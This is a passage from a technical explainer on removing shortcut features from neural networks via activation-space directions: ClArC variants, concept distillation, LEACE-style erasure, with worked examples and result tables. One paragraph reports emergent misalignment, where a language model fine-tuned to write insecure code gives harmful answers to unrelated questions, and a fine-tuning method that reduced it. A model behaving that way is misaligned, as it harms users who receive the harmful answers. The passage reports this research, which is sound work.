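In Projective ClArC, $z$ is the average activation of clean images from the class where the artifact occurs. The developer inserts $h$ as an extra layer before the head and doesn't need to change any weights. The activations of clean images should then pass through almost unchanged, but this assumes that they all have nearly the same component along $v$ and that the valid features are perpendicular to $v$.

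If the head begins by multiplying the activations by a matrix $W$, the developer can change its weights instead of adding a layer, since

$$W h(a) = (W - Wvv^\top)\,a + Wvv^\top z .$$

The second term is a constant, which the developer can add to the layer's bias.

In Augmentative ClArC, $z$ is the average activation of images with the artifact. The method applies $h$ to random inputs from every class while retraining the layers after the chosen layer. Images from all classes then have the artifact's component, so that component predicts the label less well. The earlier layers stay frozen because retraining them could move the artifact to a different direction.

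Like random tinting, this may only weaken a strong correlation. Suppose 98% of the cancerous images and 2% of the healthy ones in the two-hospital data are purple. If the program gives the purple component to a random half of all images, 99% of the cancerous images and 51% of the healthy ones will have it. A network that uses only this component is still right 74% of the time. Applying $h$ to every image would reduce its accuracy to 50%, but the head would never train on unaltered activations.

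### How the decision boundary moves

Anders and colleagues illustrate both methods with logistic regression, a linear model that converts a score into a probability. In their data, the vertical coordinate $y$ separates class A from class B, and the artifact moves some class A points to the right, along the horizontal coordinate $x$.

Suppose the clean points of class A lie around $(0.2, 1)$, those with the artifact around $(3, 1)$, and the points of class B around $(0.2, -1)$. Training might produce the score

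$$s = y + 0.5x - 0.4,$$

with a positive score meaning class A. This model classifies all three groups correctly. But a class B point with the artifact, at $(3, -1)$, scores 0.1, so the model assigns it to class A. The decision boundary, where the score is zero, is a sloping line, although a horizontal one would separate the classes.

Projective ClArC sets $x$ to 0.2 for every point, which changes the score to

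$$s' = y - 0.3 .$$

The boundary becomes a horizontal line at the height where the sloping line crossed $x = 0.2$. Clean points keep their scores, while the point $(3, -1)$ now scores −1.3, and the model correctly assigns it to class B.

The new boundary is closer to class A than to class B. Anders and colleagues suggest that a developer could correct this by using the average of all class A points as $z$. If a fifth of those points have the artifact, $v^\top z$ is 0.76 and the boundary drops to $y = 0.02$, almost halfway between the classes. This choice of $z$ also changes the clean points' scores.

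Augmentative ClArC would fail here without retraining, as Delzer and Bender explain. If it set $x$ to 3 for every point, the original model would give class B a score of 0.1 and assign everything to class A. In the logistic regression example, Anders and colleagues took the difference between the two class A averages, which is $(2.8, 0)$ with these numbers, added it to some class B points and continued training. Large values of $x$ then occurred in both classes, and the boundary turned until it resembled that of a model trained without the artifact.

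Choosing $z$ is harder when both states of the cue predict a class. If a developer projected every slide to the average of the pink hospital, whose slides are mostly healthy, an unchanged head would lean toward "healthy" for all of them. A value halfway between pink and purple would be more neutral. Delzer and Bender say more generally that whether projection needs retraining depends on how the cue is distributed in the data.

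### Retraining with the artifact in every class

Anders and colleagues first tested the augmentative approach on the digits from their SpRAy experiment, where color was a shortcut for one digit. After ordinary training, they continued training the networks with a fifth of each digit's images in that color. When they colored the whole test set, some of the original networks were only about 10% accurate, while all the retrained ones did almost as well as on ordinary images. But they colored the pixels directly, so this experiment tests color augmentation rather than a direction in latent space.

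For ImageNet, they again inserted artifacts into the images, then retrained a VGG-16 on 100 classes for ten epochs (passes through the data). They compared it with a network retrained on the same images without insertions. When every validation image contained the cutting pattern of jigsaw puzzles, the comparison network's accuracy fell sharply, while the corrected network's recovered to about 50%. Correcting for Chinese characters on cartons also clearly helped. Correcting for a small watermark on garbage trucks and for rounded image corners in the class "stole", a type of shawl, made little or no difference, partly because these artifacts hardly affected the networks anyway.

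The researchers then used CAVs, estimated with a support vector machine, at the input and at layers 4 and 10 of the network's convolutional part. They altered a random half of the inputs, mixing in the artifact at half strength instead of replacing the component completely. The corrected networks were as accurate on unaltered images as those retrained without the artifact, and did far better when the researchers added the CAV to all activations.

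The best layer to correct depended on the artifact. Correcting at the input worked best for the jigsaw pattern, and correcting at layer 10 worked best for mannequin heads, which often appear in pictures of stoles. This fits the general rule that networks represent simple features in earlier layers than complex ones.

However, the researchers used the same vector to correct the network and to test it, so a vector for the wrong feature could also give good results. To check for this, they compared attribution maps from before and after the correction. The maps showed less reliance on the jigsaw pattern, on a gray border in mountain bike pictures and on the mannequin heads. The correction didn't reduce reliance on the whole of a colored pattern in ocarina pictures, perhaps because the pattern's appearance varied too much for one direction to capture.

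### Projection without retraining

Testing with the correction's own vector is even less informative for Projective ClArC. Adding $t$ times the vector to the activations gives

$$h(a + tv) = (I - vv^\top)(a + tv) + vv^\top z = h(a),$$

because $(I - vv^\top)v = 0$. The projection cancels the addition exactly, whatever $v$ represents. Anders and colleagues acknowledge the problem, so they also tested how the vector affects the uncorrected network and how the projection affects unaltered images.

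On 100 ImageNet classes, they divided each image's class scores by the largest absolute score and averaged the results. Adding the mannequin-head direction at layer 4 lowered the average score of the true class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised that of "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. The direction therefore represented something the network associated with stoles. With projection, the average scores were 0.87 for the true class and 0.11 for "stole". On unaltered images, projection changed the averages by no more than 0.03.

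Attribution maps again showed that the effect of the projection depends on the layer. One computer-rendered laptop lid appears in many images of the class "laptop". Projection at layer 4 removed the outline, but projection at layer 10 also removed parts of the picture printed on the lid. The images with rounded corners all showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the labels couldn't separate the corners from the stole. Projection at layer 4 suppressed the corners, but projection at layer 10 mainly suppressed the stole, which is valid evidence for the class.

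The next test used ISIC 2019, a collection of skin lesion photographs in which colorful band-aids appear only beside benign moles. The researchers trained a VGG-16 to 82.15% accuracy on held-out images. The table shows the average probabilities the model assigned to the true class and to "mole" on the training images. The two averages can sum to more than 1 because "mole" is the true class for many images.

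| Change to the activations | True class | Mole |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Band-aid direction added at the input | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| The same, with projection | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Band-aid direction added at layer 4 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| The same, with projection | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Band-aid direction added at layer 10 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| The same, with projection | 0.96 | 0.52 |

At the input, adding the direction made the network less confident in both, so the vector didn't represent a sign of moles. Projection still restored most of the original probabilities, which confirms that this part of the test provides little information about the vector. At layers 4 and 10, adding the direction pushed predictions toward "mole". The attribution maps were much more precise at layer 10, where projection made the network rely less on the band-aids and more on the moles. At layer 4, projection sometimes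 reduced reliance on the moles too.

The results were weaker on Adience, a dataset of face photographs. A VGG-16 trained to predict gender reached 94.02% accuracy but used shirt collars as a sign that someone was male. The researchers estimated the direction from pictures of men with and without collars. Adding it at layer 10 raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94, but projection then lowered the probability to 0.40, below the original value. The researchers suspect the direction also represented other features common in pictures of men, such as uncovered ears.

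The next table shows how often projection changed a prediction, as a percentage of those that were originally wrong or right.

| Layer | Men, wrong to right | Men, right to wrong | Women, wrong to right | Women, right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 15.7% | 0.7% | 7.6% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 0.3% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

Projection corrected a larger share of the wrong predictions than the share of right ones it made wrong, but overall accuracy fell because most predictions were already right. If both groups were the same size and had the same initial accuracy, the loss at layer 10 would be about 0.3 percentage points. The attribution maps suggest that the direction did not transfer well to pictures of women. In some pictures, it responded to long hair or a pearl necklace as it would to a collar, and in one, projection increased the network's reliance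 on a real collar.

Anders and colleagues don't expect Projective ClArC to improve generalization, because the weights never adapt to other features. They value it for giving a fairer estimate of how well a network performs without the artifact. The main difficulty for a developer who still wants to use it is choosing the layer. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* with another small change to one layer's weights. The effect on a ResNet-18 varied substantially between layers, and they argue that no fixed choice of layer is guaranteed to be best.

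### The one clear color cue

Most of these artifacts are localized. In most images, a mask could cover the band-aids, collars, borders, watermarks and mannequin heads. The laptop lid is harder to classify because it is part of the object. Only the color of the digits is clearly non-localized, since it covers the same strokes that define their shape.

Anders and colleagues also tested projection on the digits, this time changing the color in the test images so that the test did not depend on the CAV. The corrected networks did better than the originals when half or all of the test digits were colored, and the advantage grew with the share of colored digits. Projecting out a random direction instead made accuracy much worse, so the CAV contained useful information about the color.

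Coloring more of the digits still lowered the corrected networks' average accuracy, and the results varied widely. The researchers suggest that a CAV estimated from images of one digit may not fit the others, a problem that also appeared with the collars. The direction represented color more precisely at the input than after the first convolutional layer. For blue digits, the classifier behind the CAV correctly relied mostly on the red and green channels, since turning a white digit blue lowers its red and green values.

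This is evidence that projection can weaken a color shortcut, but it comes from a small network and an artificially added color. A stain varies from slide to slide and changes with the amount of tissue, so one fixed component may describe it less well.

### Correcting only some images

Projective ClArC alters every image, including those without the artifact, and it treats all classes alike. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that recognizes horses by the striped hurdles they jump over. Suppressing stripes would correct this shortcut, but the network also needs stripes to distinguish zebras from horses.

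Their method, Reactive ClArC, runs the network on an image once without any correction. It then decides which artifacts, if any, to suppress. If there are none, the original prediction stands. Otherwise, it projects the activations and runs the head again. They tested three conditions:

- The network predicted a class associated with the artifact.
- A linear classifier detected the artifact in the activations.
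- Both of these were true.

They also suggest conditions they didn't test, such as an attribution map that shows reliance on the artifact, or an expert's decision after inspecting the image.

An image may contain several artifacts. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are their CAVs, and let $z$ be the average activation of images with none of them. The correction is

$$h(a) = a - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top(a - z).$$

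The formula gives the point $p$ closest to $a$ that has the same components as $z$ along every CAV, so $V^\top(p - z) = 0$. The shortest path from $a$ to such a point moves only along the directions in $V$, so $p = a - V\lambda$ for some vector of weights $\lambda$. Substituting this into the condition gives $V^\top V\lambda = V^\top(a - z)$, and solving for $\lambda$ gives the formula. With a single unit vector, $V^\top V$ is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

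The factor $(V^\top V)^{-1}$ matters when the CAVs aren't perpendicular. Take $v_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, $z = (0, 0, 0)$ and $a = (3, 1, 5)$. Removing the component of $a$ along $v_1$ gives $(0, 1, 5)$. Then removing the component along $v_2$ gives $(-0.48, 0.36, 5)$, which has a component along $v_1$ again. The formula gives $(0, 0, 5)$, which has no component along either CAV. A developer could use the formula for the two directions needed to describe three hospitals.

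Removing several directions can change clean images considerably. In a three-dimensional example, Bareeva and colleagues placed the clean points of class 1 around $(0, 8, 0)$ and those with its two artifacts around $(1, 8, 8)$ and $(1, 1, 8)$. Class 2 had no artifacts and lay around $(6, 1, 1)$. If the CAVs are the differences between the class 1 centers, projection moves the center of class 2 to about $(5.8, 8, -0.7)$, which raises its second coordinate from 1 to 8, the value for clean class 1 points. In a test with a small network, projection moved many class 2 points across the decision boundary, while both the class condition and the artifact condition preserved accuracy.

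### Results on clean images

Bareeva and colleagues tested the method on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds, and on ISIC 2019. In one version of FunnyBirds, they added up to ten types of background object to half the images in one of ten classes. In ISIC 2019, they corrected for band-aids, pen marks on the skin and light reflections, which they had found with the procedure from *Reveal to Revise* (2023). They applied all corrections after the last convolutional layer and estimated the CAVs with the pattern formula of Pahde and colleagues. The table gives accuracy on clean images.

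| Images and network | Uncorrected | Projective | Reactive, class | Reactive, artifact | Reactive, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 93.3% | 3.6% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Birds, VGG-16 | 91.8% | 4.6% | 91.8% | 87.6% | 91.8% |
| Birds, EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6% | 10.7% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Skin, VGG-16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
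| Skin, EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |

Projecting out all ten directions reduced the bird classifiers' accuracy to chance or slightly above it. Accuracy on skin images fell by 16 to 34 points, because the artifacts' directions overlap with those that represent the classes. Anders and colleagues saw almost no effect on unaltered ImageNet images, but they suppressed only one artifact at a time. In Bareeva and colleagues' bird experiments, accuracy fell further as they suppressed more artifacts.

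A correction that never acts would also keep accuracy high on clean images, so Bareeva and colleagues tested the reactive method with a reflection added to every skin image in the test set. The class condition raised ResNet-18's accuracy on these images from 50.1% to 59.5%, VGG-16's from 20.1% to 47.7% and EfficientNet-B0's from 57.9% to 65.7%. The artifact condition was less reliable and lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 46.2%. For VGG-16, ordinary projection did best, with 56.8%. When every image contains the artifact, projection can't harm clean images, and it doesn't depend on a detector that might miss the artifact.

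A second bird experiment shows how a condition can fail. The researchers used two classes of birds, added a green box to a third of the class 0 training images, and labeled those images class 1. With projection, ResNet-18 correctly classified 100% of class 0 birds with the box but only 40.1% of clean birds. These accuracies, and an F1 score of 28.6% on clean birds, are consistent with a network that assigns every bird to class 0. The class condition also gave 40.1% on clean birds, because every clean bird correctly predicted as class 1 triggered the correction. The artifact condition avoided this and gave an accuracy of 97.6% on clean birds and 97.0% on class 0 birds with the box. For the other two networks, no version of ClArC restored accuracy on birds with the box.

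These artifacts are objects, marks and spots of light, so the experiments don't show how Reactive ClArC would handle a color cast. For brightened radiographs, it could use a detector to correct only the altered images. For stained tissue, it could move only the purple slides to the pink average, but the head would then treat them as coming from the mostly healthy hospital and might miss some cancers.

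## Can a model be trained to ignore the direction?

Projective ClArC doesn't adapt the model head to the missing component, and Augmentative ClArC does so only indirectly, by training the head on altered activations. Dreyer and colleagues proposed a more direct method, Right Reason ClArC. It fine-tunes the head while penalizing any change in the output when an image's activations move slightly along the artifact's direction.

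### One direction instead of many pixels

Let $a$ be an image's activations at the chosen layer, $\tilde f$ the head and $v$ the CAV. The derivative of the output along $v$ is $\nabla_a \tilde f(a)\cdot v$, and the penalty is its square:

$$L_{RR} = \big(\nabla_a \tilde f(a)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

Training minimizes the usual classification loss plus $\lambda$ times this term. The term is the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, applied to activations instead of pixels and restricted to one direction. The pixel penalty squares the derivative at each marked position and adds the squares, while Right Reason ClArC weights the derivatives by the entries of $v$, adds them, and squares the sum.

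In the earlier example, the layer has one channel for mean brightness and one for contrast, and the head gives them the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. With $v = (1, 0)$, the penalty is $w_1^2$, so minimizing it removes the brightness shortcut without penalizing the use of contrast.

Tangent Prop achieved this with a formula for the cue. If the layer computes $a = Wx$ and the artifact adds a pattern $c$ to the image, the artifact's direction is $v = Wc$, and the chain rule gives

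$$\nabla_a\tilde f \cdot v = \nabla_x f\cdot c .$$

In this linear case, the two penalties are the same, but Right Reason ClArC estimates the direction from labeled images, so the developer doesn't need the formula.

With a linear head, the penalty also resembles projection. If class $c$ has the weight vector $w_c$, the derivative of its score along $v$ is $w_c\cdot v$ for every image, and a strong penalty pushes this number toward zero. Projection sets it to zero immediately, but the other weights stay as they were. For example, take two channels with

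$$a = q\,(1, 0) + y\,(1, 1),$$

where $q$ is the artifact and $y$ the valid feature. Projection along $(1, 0)$ turns the weights $(1, 0.2)$ into $(0, 0.2)$, so the score now responds only weakly to $y$. Under the penalty, training continues and can raise the second weight to compensate.

Penalizing a poorly aligned CAV leaves part of the shortcut in place. For activations of this form, the classifier's CAV is $(1, -1)$. Penalizing that direction makes the two weights equal, so the score becomes a multiple of $q + 2y$, which still contains the artifact. In Dreyer and colleagues' tests, CAVs from the pattern formula led to significantly higher accuracy on images with the artifact than CAVs from classifiers.

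### Which outputs to penalize

A classifier computes one score per class. Let $g_c$ be the derivative of class $c$'s score along $v$. Dreyer and colleagues give each class a number $m_c$ and penalize

$$\Big(\sum_c m_c\, g_c\Big)^2 .$$

Setting every $m_c$ to 1 covers all classes, but their contributions can cancel. If the artifact raises one of two scores and lowers the other, with $g = (2, -2)$, the penalty is zero. The sum measures only how far the artifact shifts all scores together, which doesn't affect the probabilities because they depend on differences between scores.

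Dreyer and colleagues therefore set each $m_c$ to $+1$ or $-1$ at random for every image. In the example, equal signs give a penalty of 0 and opposite signs give 16, so the average is 8, which is $2^2 + (-2)^2$. In general, the products of different classes average to zero and leave $\sum_c g_c^2$, so every class with a nonzero $g_c$ adds to the average penalty.

In practice, random signs improved the results for VGG-16 only slightly. Setting all the numbers to 1 evidently works better than the example suggests, perhaps because the classes share weights inside the head. Using log-probabilities, as the pixel penalty does, instead of scores greatly increased accuracy on clean radiographs but did not remove a timestamp shortcut in ImageNet.

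To correct a single class, the developer sets its $m_c$ to 1 and all the others to 0.

### Why the earlier layers stay frozen

As with Augmentative ClArC, retraining the earlier layers could move the artifact away from the CAV. In the brightness example, an earlier layer might start adding brightness to the contrast channel. The derivative along $(1, 0)$ could then fall to zero while the score still depended on brightness. The penalty would favor this change, because it lowers the loss while keeping a useful cue.

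Dreyer and colleagues therefore freeze every layer up to and including the one where they estimate the CAV, which limits what the network can learn as a replacement. They used the last convolutional layer, so the head could only recombine features the network already had. They suggest a developer could later unfreeze the network and fine-tune it on clean data.

### Four artifacts and three networks

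The main experiment covers two non-localized cues and two localized ones:

- **Brightness.** The researchers brightened 20% of the hand radiographs in one of five age classes.
- **Hidden message.** They overwrote the last bits of each color value in 8 to 12.5% of the melanoma images.
- **Timestamp.** They added a timestamp to half of the ImageNet photographs of a tench, a freshwater fish. To strengthen the shortcut, they also added it to 0.1% of images from all classes and relabeled those as tench.
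- **Collar.** In celebrity portraits, people with visible collars are rarely blond. This correlation was already in the data, and the task was to recognize blond hair.

They fine-tuned all networks for ten epochs, including the uncorrected ones. For Projective ClArC, they applied the projection after this ordinary fine-tuning. All the ClArC methods used CAVs from the pattern formula. For the pixel penalty, the masks covered the whole image when the cue did. The table gives percent accuracy on clean test images, then on biased ones. For the collars, the biased images are portraits in which a collar is visible.

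| Network and correction | Brightness | Hidden message | Timestamp | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VGG-16**, none | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 93.7 / 82.8 |
| Pixel penalty | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 93.7 / 91.2 |
| Augmentative | 77.8 / 69.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 93.0 / 90.4 |
| Projective | 78.9 / 77.4 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 56.6 / 60.8 |
| Right Reason | 78.8 / 77.7 | 74.3 / 57.0 | 68.5 / 62.6 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
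| **ResNet-18**, none | 75.1 / 46.3 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 66.7 / 52.9 | 96.8 / 58.3 |
| Pixel penalty | 74.5 / 47.9 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 66.4 / 59.1 | 95.5 / 74.7 |
| Augmentative | 74.8 / 57.4 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 65.0 / 63.3 | 96.1 / 62.9 |
| Projective | 75.0 / 70.7 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 96.5 / 64.4 |
| Right Reason | 71.1 / 74.2 | 78.5 / 71.2 | 66.5 / 64.0 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
| **EfficientNet-B0**, none | 78.2 / 44.3 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 96.6 / 58.3 |
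| Pixel penalty | 78.4 / 49.6 | 83.1 / 68.7 | 73.9 / 59.1 | 95.4 / 75.6 |
| Augmentative | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 96.7 / 60.6 |
| Projective | 65.2 / 35.1 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 96.8 / 55.0 |
| Right Reason | 77.6 / 70.3 | 78.7 / 75.6 | 73.9 / 70.8 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

Right Reason ClArC had the highest accuracy on biased images in all twelve comparisons, including one tie. Some of its leads are too small to matter. On brightened radiographs, VGG-16 reached 77.7% with Right Reason ClArC and 77.4% with Projective ClArC, each with a standard error of 1.2 points. On the same images, Right Reason ClArC led Projective ClArC by 3.5 points with ResNet-18 and by 35.2 points with EfficientNet-B0.

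Projection failed badly in several cases. It reduced EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean skin images from 84.2% to 19.7% and VGG-16's on clean portraits from 93.7% to 56.6%. On brightened radiographs, EfficientNet-B0 did worse with projection than without any correction. Yang and colleagues, who propose a competing method, found that projection narrowed the gap between clean images and those with the artifact on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but lowered clean accuracy to a level they call unacceptable.

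The pixel penalty did not help VGG-16 on the radiographs because the search for the best strength yielded $\lambda = 0.05$, from a range that went up to ten million. At that setting, even the network's measured sensitivity to brightness stayed the same. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that the pixel penalty works well only on localized cues. The collar results support this, since the pixel penalty came within about two points of Right Reason ClArC on them. But the timestamp is also localized, and the pixel penalty gained only about 6 points on it, similar to the 4 to 8 points it gained on the hidden message.

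Right Reason ClArC also lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points for EfficientNet-B0 on skin images and by 4.0 points for ResNet-18 on radiographs. The first drop is several times the standard error, so the paper's claim that the method doesn't significantly harm clean accuracy is too strong. Dreyer and colleagues do say they expect some loss when the artifact's direction overlaps with useful features.

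The hidden message shows the limits of penalizing a single direction. In VGG-16, the average size of the derivative along the CAV fell by 97%, yet accuracy was 17 points lower on images with the message than on clean ones. Overwriting the last bits barely changes the visible lesion, so lost information probably explains little of this gap. The message may affect activations in directions that the CAV doesn't cover. The network's response may also be nonlinear, which penalties on derivatives can miss.

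Pahde and colleagues later applied the ClArC methods to chest X-rays, after brightening some of the X-rays that showed enlarged hearts. They used the pixel penalty only for artifacts that a mask can isolate. They report reducing shortcuts in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer across their medical datasets. The group that developed the method produced all these results, but Delzer and Bender have since tested it independently on small, strongly biased datasets.

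### Strength and training time

The best penalty strength ranged from $10^8$ for VGG-16 on the radiographs to $5\times 10^{11}$ for EfficientNet-B0 on the same images. A developer therefore can't reuse a value from another network and needs validation images that reveal the shortcut. As the strength increased, accuracy on biased images rose to a peak and then fell. Past the peak, the heatmaps for the two non-localized cues stopped making sense, and very strong penalties made accuracy worse with each additional epoch. Weak penalties needed more epochs to take effect.

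The penalty requires an extra backward pass, but only from the output to the layer with the CAV. On average, this increased VGG-16's training time by about 20%, compared with 73% for the pixel penalty, whose backward pass continues to the image. The difference was much larger for EfficientNet-B0, where an epoch on the skin images took 105 seconds without a penalty, 108 with Right Reason ClArC and 1,383 with the pixel penalty. Augmentative ClArC takes about as long as ordinary training.

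### Forgetting a timestamp for one class

Dreyer and colleagues tested whether a network could unlearn a spurious link between timestamps and "tench", a fish class, without getting worse at recognizing objects for which digits are good evidence, such as digital clocks. For each network, they added a timestamp to images from all classes and picked the 20 classes whose scores rose most. VGG-16's list included "digital clock", "scoreboard", "menu" and "book jacket".

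Augmentative and Projective ClArC clearly reduced VGG-16's accuracy on clean images of these classes. Right Reason ClArC and the pixel penalty both preserved that accuracy when they targeted only "tench". When Right Reason ClArC penalized all classes, accuracy fell much as it did with Augmentative and Projective ClArC.

With ResNet-18, projection unexpectedly improved accuracy on the related classes. Dreyer and colleagues explain that projection adds some of the timestamp direction to images that have less of it than the reference value. This can make the network more likely to recognize a menu.

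Penalizing a timestamp's effect on one class's score may not stop it from affecting predictions, because predictions depend on differences between scores. Suppose there are two classes and a timestamp changes their scores by $(2, -2)$. If training changes this to $(0, -4)$, the penalty on the first class disappears, but the timestamp still raises that class's score by 4 relative to the other. The comparison above used clean images, so it can't show whether this happened. A developer should also test the corrected network on images of other classes with a timestamp added.

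### Borrowing the direction from another network

Right Reason ClArC needs images with and without the artifact, preferably from the same class. If every zero in a training set of colored digits is red, the set has no zeros without that color. *Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023) instead defines the color with separate pictures. It uses about 150 of them to learn a CAV that distinguishes plain colored patches from white shapes on a black background.

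A biased network may not represent color separately from the digits, so the CAV comes from a teacher, DINO, a large vision transformer trained on many unlabeled images. A small network translates the teacher's activations into those of the digit classifier, and a linear classifier then finds the color direction in the translated activations.

The penalty, which they call the concept loss, is

$$L_C = \big|\cos(\nabla_a L,\ v)\big| ,$$

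where $L$ is a loss computed from the activations. It depends on the angle between the gradient and the CAV but not on the gradient's length. A gradient of $(4, 1)$ has a cosine of 0.97 with $(1, 0)$. Changing it to $(4, 40)$ lowers the cosine to 0.10, although the sensitivity along $(1, 0)$ is still 4. The network can therefore reduce this penalty by relying more on other features, without relying less on color.

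For $L$, Gupta and colleagues use the average squared distance between an image's activations $a$ and several typical points for its class, called prototypes. The gradient of this distance is $2(a - \bar P)$, where $\bar P$ is the average of the prototypes. The formula doesn't include the head, so the penalty acts on the earlier layers, which Right Reason ClArC would freeze. It pushes images toward their class average along the color direction. But if all zeros are red, they should hardly differ in color anyway, so the formula alone doesn't explain why the method helps.

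The direction can also move during training, since the earlier layers aren't frozen. In one run, the weighted concept loss fell from 106 to 9.5 within 200 steps, then jumped to 20.6 when the researchers re-estimated the CAV. Part of the initial drop may therefore have come from the activations moving relative to the old CAV. Regular updates to the CAV changed the final accuracy by less than 0.3 points, so the researchers kept it fixed.

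They tested the method on Rieger and colleagues' colored digits and corner patches, and on a new dataset, TextureMNIST, in which each digit class has its own texture during training. The table gives accuracy on test images that break the correlation.

| Training method | Colors | Corner patches | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.1% | 52.8% | 11.2% |
| Squared input gradients | 0.1% | 99.0% | 11.4% |
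| Expected Gradients | 10.0% | 97.8% | 10.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | 31.0% | 97.2% | 10.2% |
| Concept loss without a teacher | 27.0% | 87.5% | 38.7% |
| Concept distillation | 41.8% | 98.6% | 48.8% |
| Concept distillation and pixel penalty | 50.9% | 99.0% | 56.6% |

Concept distillation outperformed the pixel-based methods on both non-localized cues. The texture comparison is somewhat unfair to those methods, because Gupta and colleagues gave them the rule that single pixels shouldn't matter. That rule suits color, but a texture, like a shape, depends on how pixels relate to each other. Even the best results are far below what a digit classifier normally achieves.

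The teacher and the prototypes both contributed to the result on colored digits. Accuracy was 30.9% when the teacher was kept but the ordinary classification loss replaced the prototypes. With neither, accuracy was 10.0%, no better than guessing.

The teacher must also have learned the concept. Replacing DINO with a small network trained on ordinary gray digits reduced accuracy to 23.6%, below the result without any teacher. A small teacher trained on digits with only a weak color correlation gave 40.5%. For stained tissue, a developer would need a teacher that represents stain color separately from disease.

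Gupta and colleagues also tested their method on a shortcut in real photographs. A network had to recognize gender, but in its training data almost all the women were young and almost all the men were old. Age is hard to mask because it shows in many parts of a face. The method raised accuracy on portraits of old women and young men from 56.9% to 63.0%.

### Removing directions from a language model

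*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies a related idea to language models. Researchers find directions in the activations that represent unwanted concepts, then project them out during fine-tuning. This also blocks the gradients along those directions, so the model can't learn to use them. After fine-tuning, the model runs without the projection. In one task, the model had to choose a pronoun by grammar, but gender stereotypes about professions predicted the right answer in all the training examples. On this and similar tasks, accuracy on examples with the correlation reversed rose in some cases from near 0% to near 100%. The method also reduced emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Misaligned answers became 18 times rarer in one model and 6 times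 rarer in another. Follow-up tests showed that in one model, changing only the activations worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, it didn't help, but blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. Unlike Right Reason ClArC, the method has no term that weakens an existing dependence on the direction, so it is better suited to preventing a new shortcut than to correcting an old one. It also failed when the unwanted concept was too similar to the intended one, such as two related points of grammar.

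## When does removing a direction fail or harm the task?

Suppressing a direction in latent space can fail to remove the cue, because the activations still contain it outside that direction, or can remove valid information along with the cue. Both problems are central to research on concept erasure, which aims to remove a chosen attribute from a network's activations. Much of this research uses language models and attributes such as gender, but the mathematics is the same for images.

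### When the cue survives

A cue has been linearly erased when no linear predictor of it can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that this happens exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the cue, for example for pink and purple slides. The result holds for every convex loss, including the usual classification loss.

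One half of the proof shows that if all groups have the same average activation, no linear score does better than a constant guess. A group's average linear score equals the score of its average activation, so all groups have the same average score. With a convex loss, replacing each image's score with its group's average doesn't increase the average loss. Because that average is the same for every group, the replacement is a constant guess.

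Let $d$ be the difference between two groups' average activations. Projecting out a CAV $v$ of length 1 changes it to

$$d' = d - (v\cdot d)\,v ,$$

which is zero only if $v$ is parallel to $d$. Suppose $d = (1, 0)$, but noise has turned a classifier's CAV to $v = (1,-1)/\sqrt 2$. Then

$$d' = (1, 0) - (0.5, -0.5) = (0.5,\ 0.5).$$

About 71% of the difference remains, and the head can still use it. In general, removing a CAV with cosine similarity $s$ to $d$ leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1-s^2}$ of the difference, so even a similarity of 0.9 leaves 44%.

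Bareeva and colleagues added a green box to pictures of birds and compared the resulting change in a ResNet-18's activations with CAVs for the box. CAVs from the pattern formula had a similarity to this change of 0.56 when estimated from the original dataset and 0.82 when estimated from pairs of images that differed only in the box. Projecting them out would leave roughly 83% and 57% of the change's magnitude (√(1 − s²) for similarity s). Classifier CAVs had similarities of only 0.04 and 0.10, so projecting them out would leave nearly all of it.

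A pattern is a difference between group averages, so projecting it out always meets the theorem's condition on the images used to estimate the pattern, even if the groups also differ in something other than the cue.

The theorem's guarantee is also weaker than it seems because, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, a linear score can still rank the groups differently when their averages are equal. Suppose a score takes the values −1, −1 and 2 in one group and is always 0 in the other. Both averages are 0, so training a linear predictor with a convex loss gains nothing. Yet a threshold at −0.5 puts two thirds of the first group and all of the second on the correct side, for an average accuracy of 83%.

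### When the task loses information

Now suppose the head uses only the first coordinate, which contains the task feature, and ignores the second, which contains the cue. No correction is necessary, but a developer projects along $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ with a reference value of $v^\top z = 1$. An image with activations $(5, 5)$ has a component of 7 along $v$, so the projection gives

$$(5, 5) - (7-1)\,(0.6, 0.8) = (1.4,\ 0.2).$$

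The value that the head uses falls from 5 to 1.4. For an image with the same task feature but no cue, $(5, 0)$, it falls only to 3.8. For any image, the new first coordinate is

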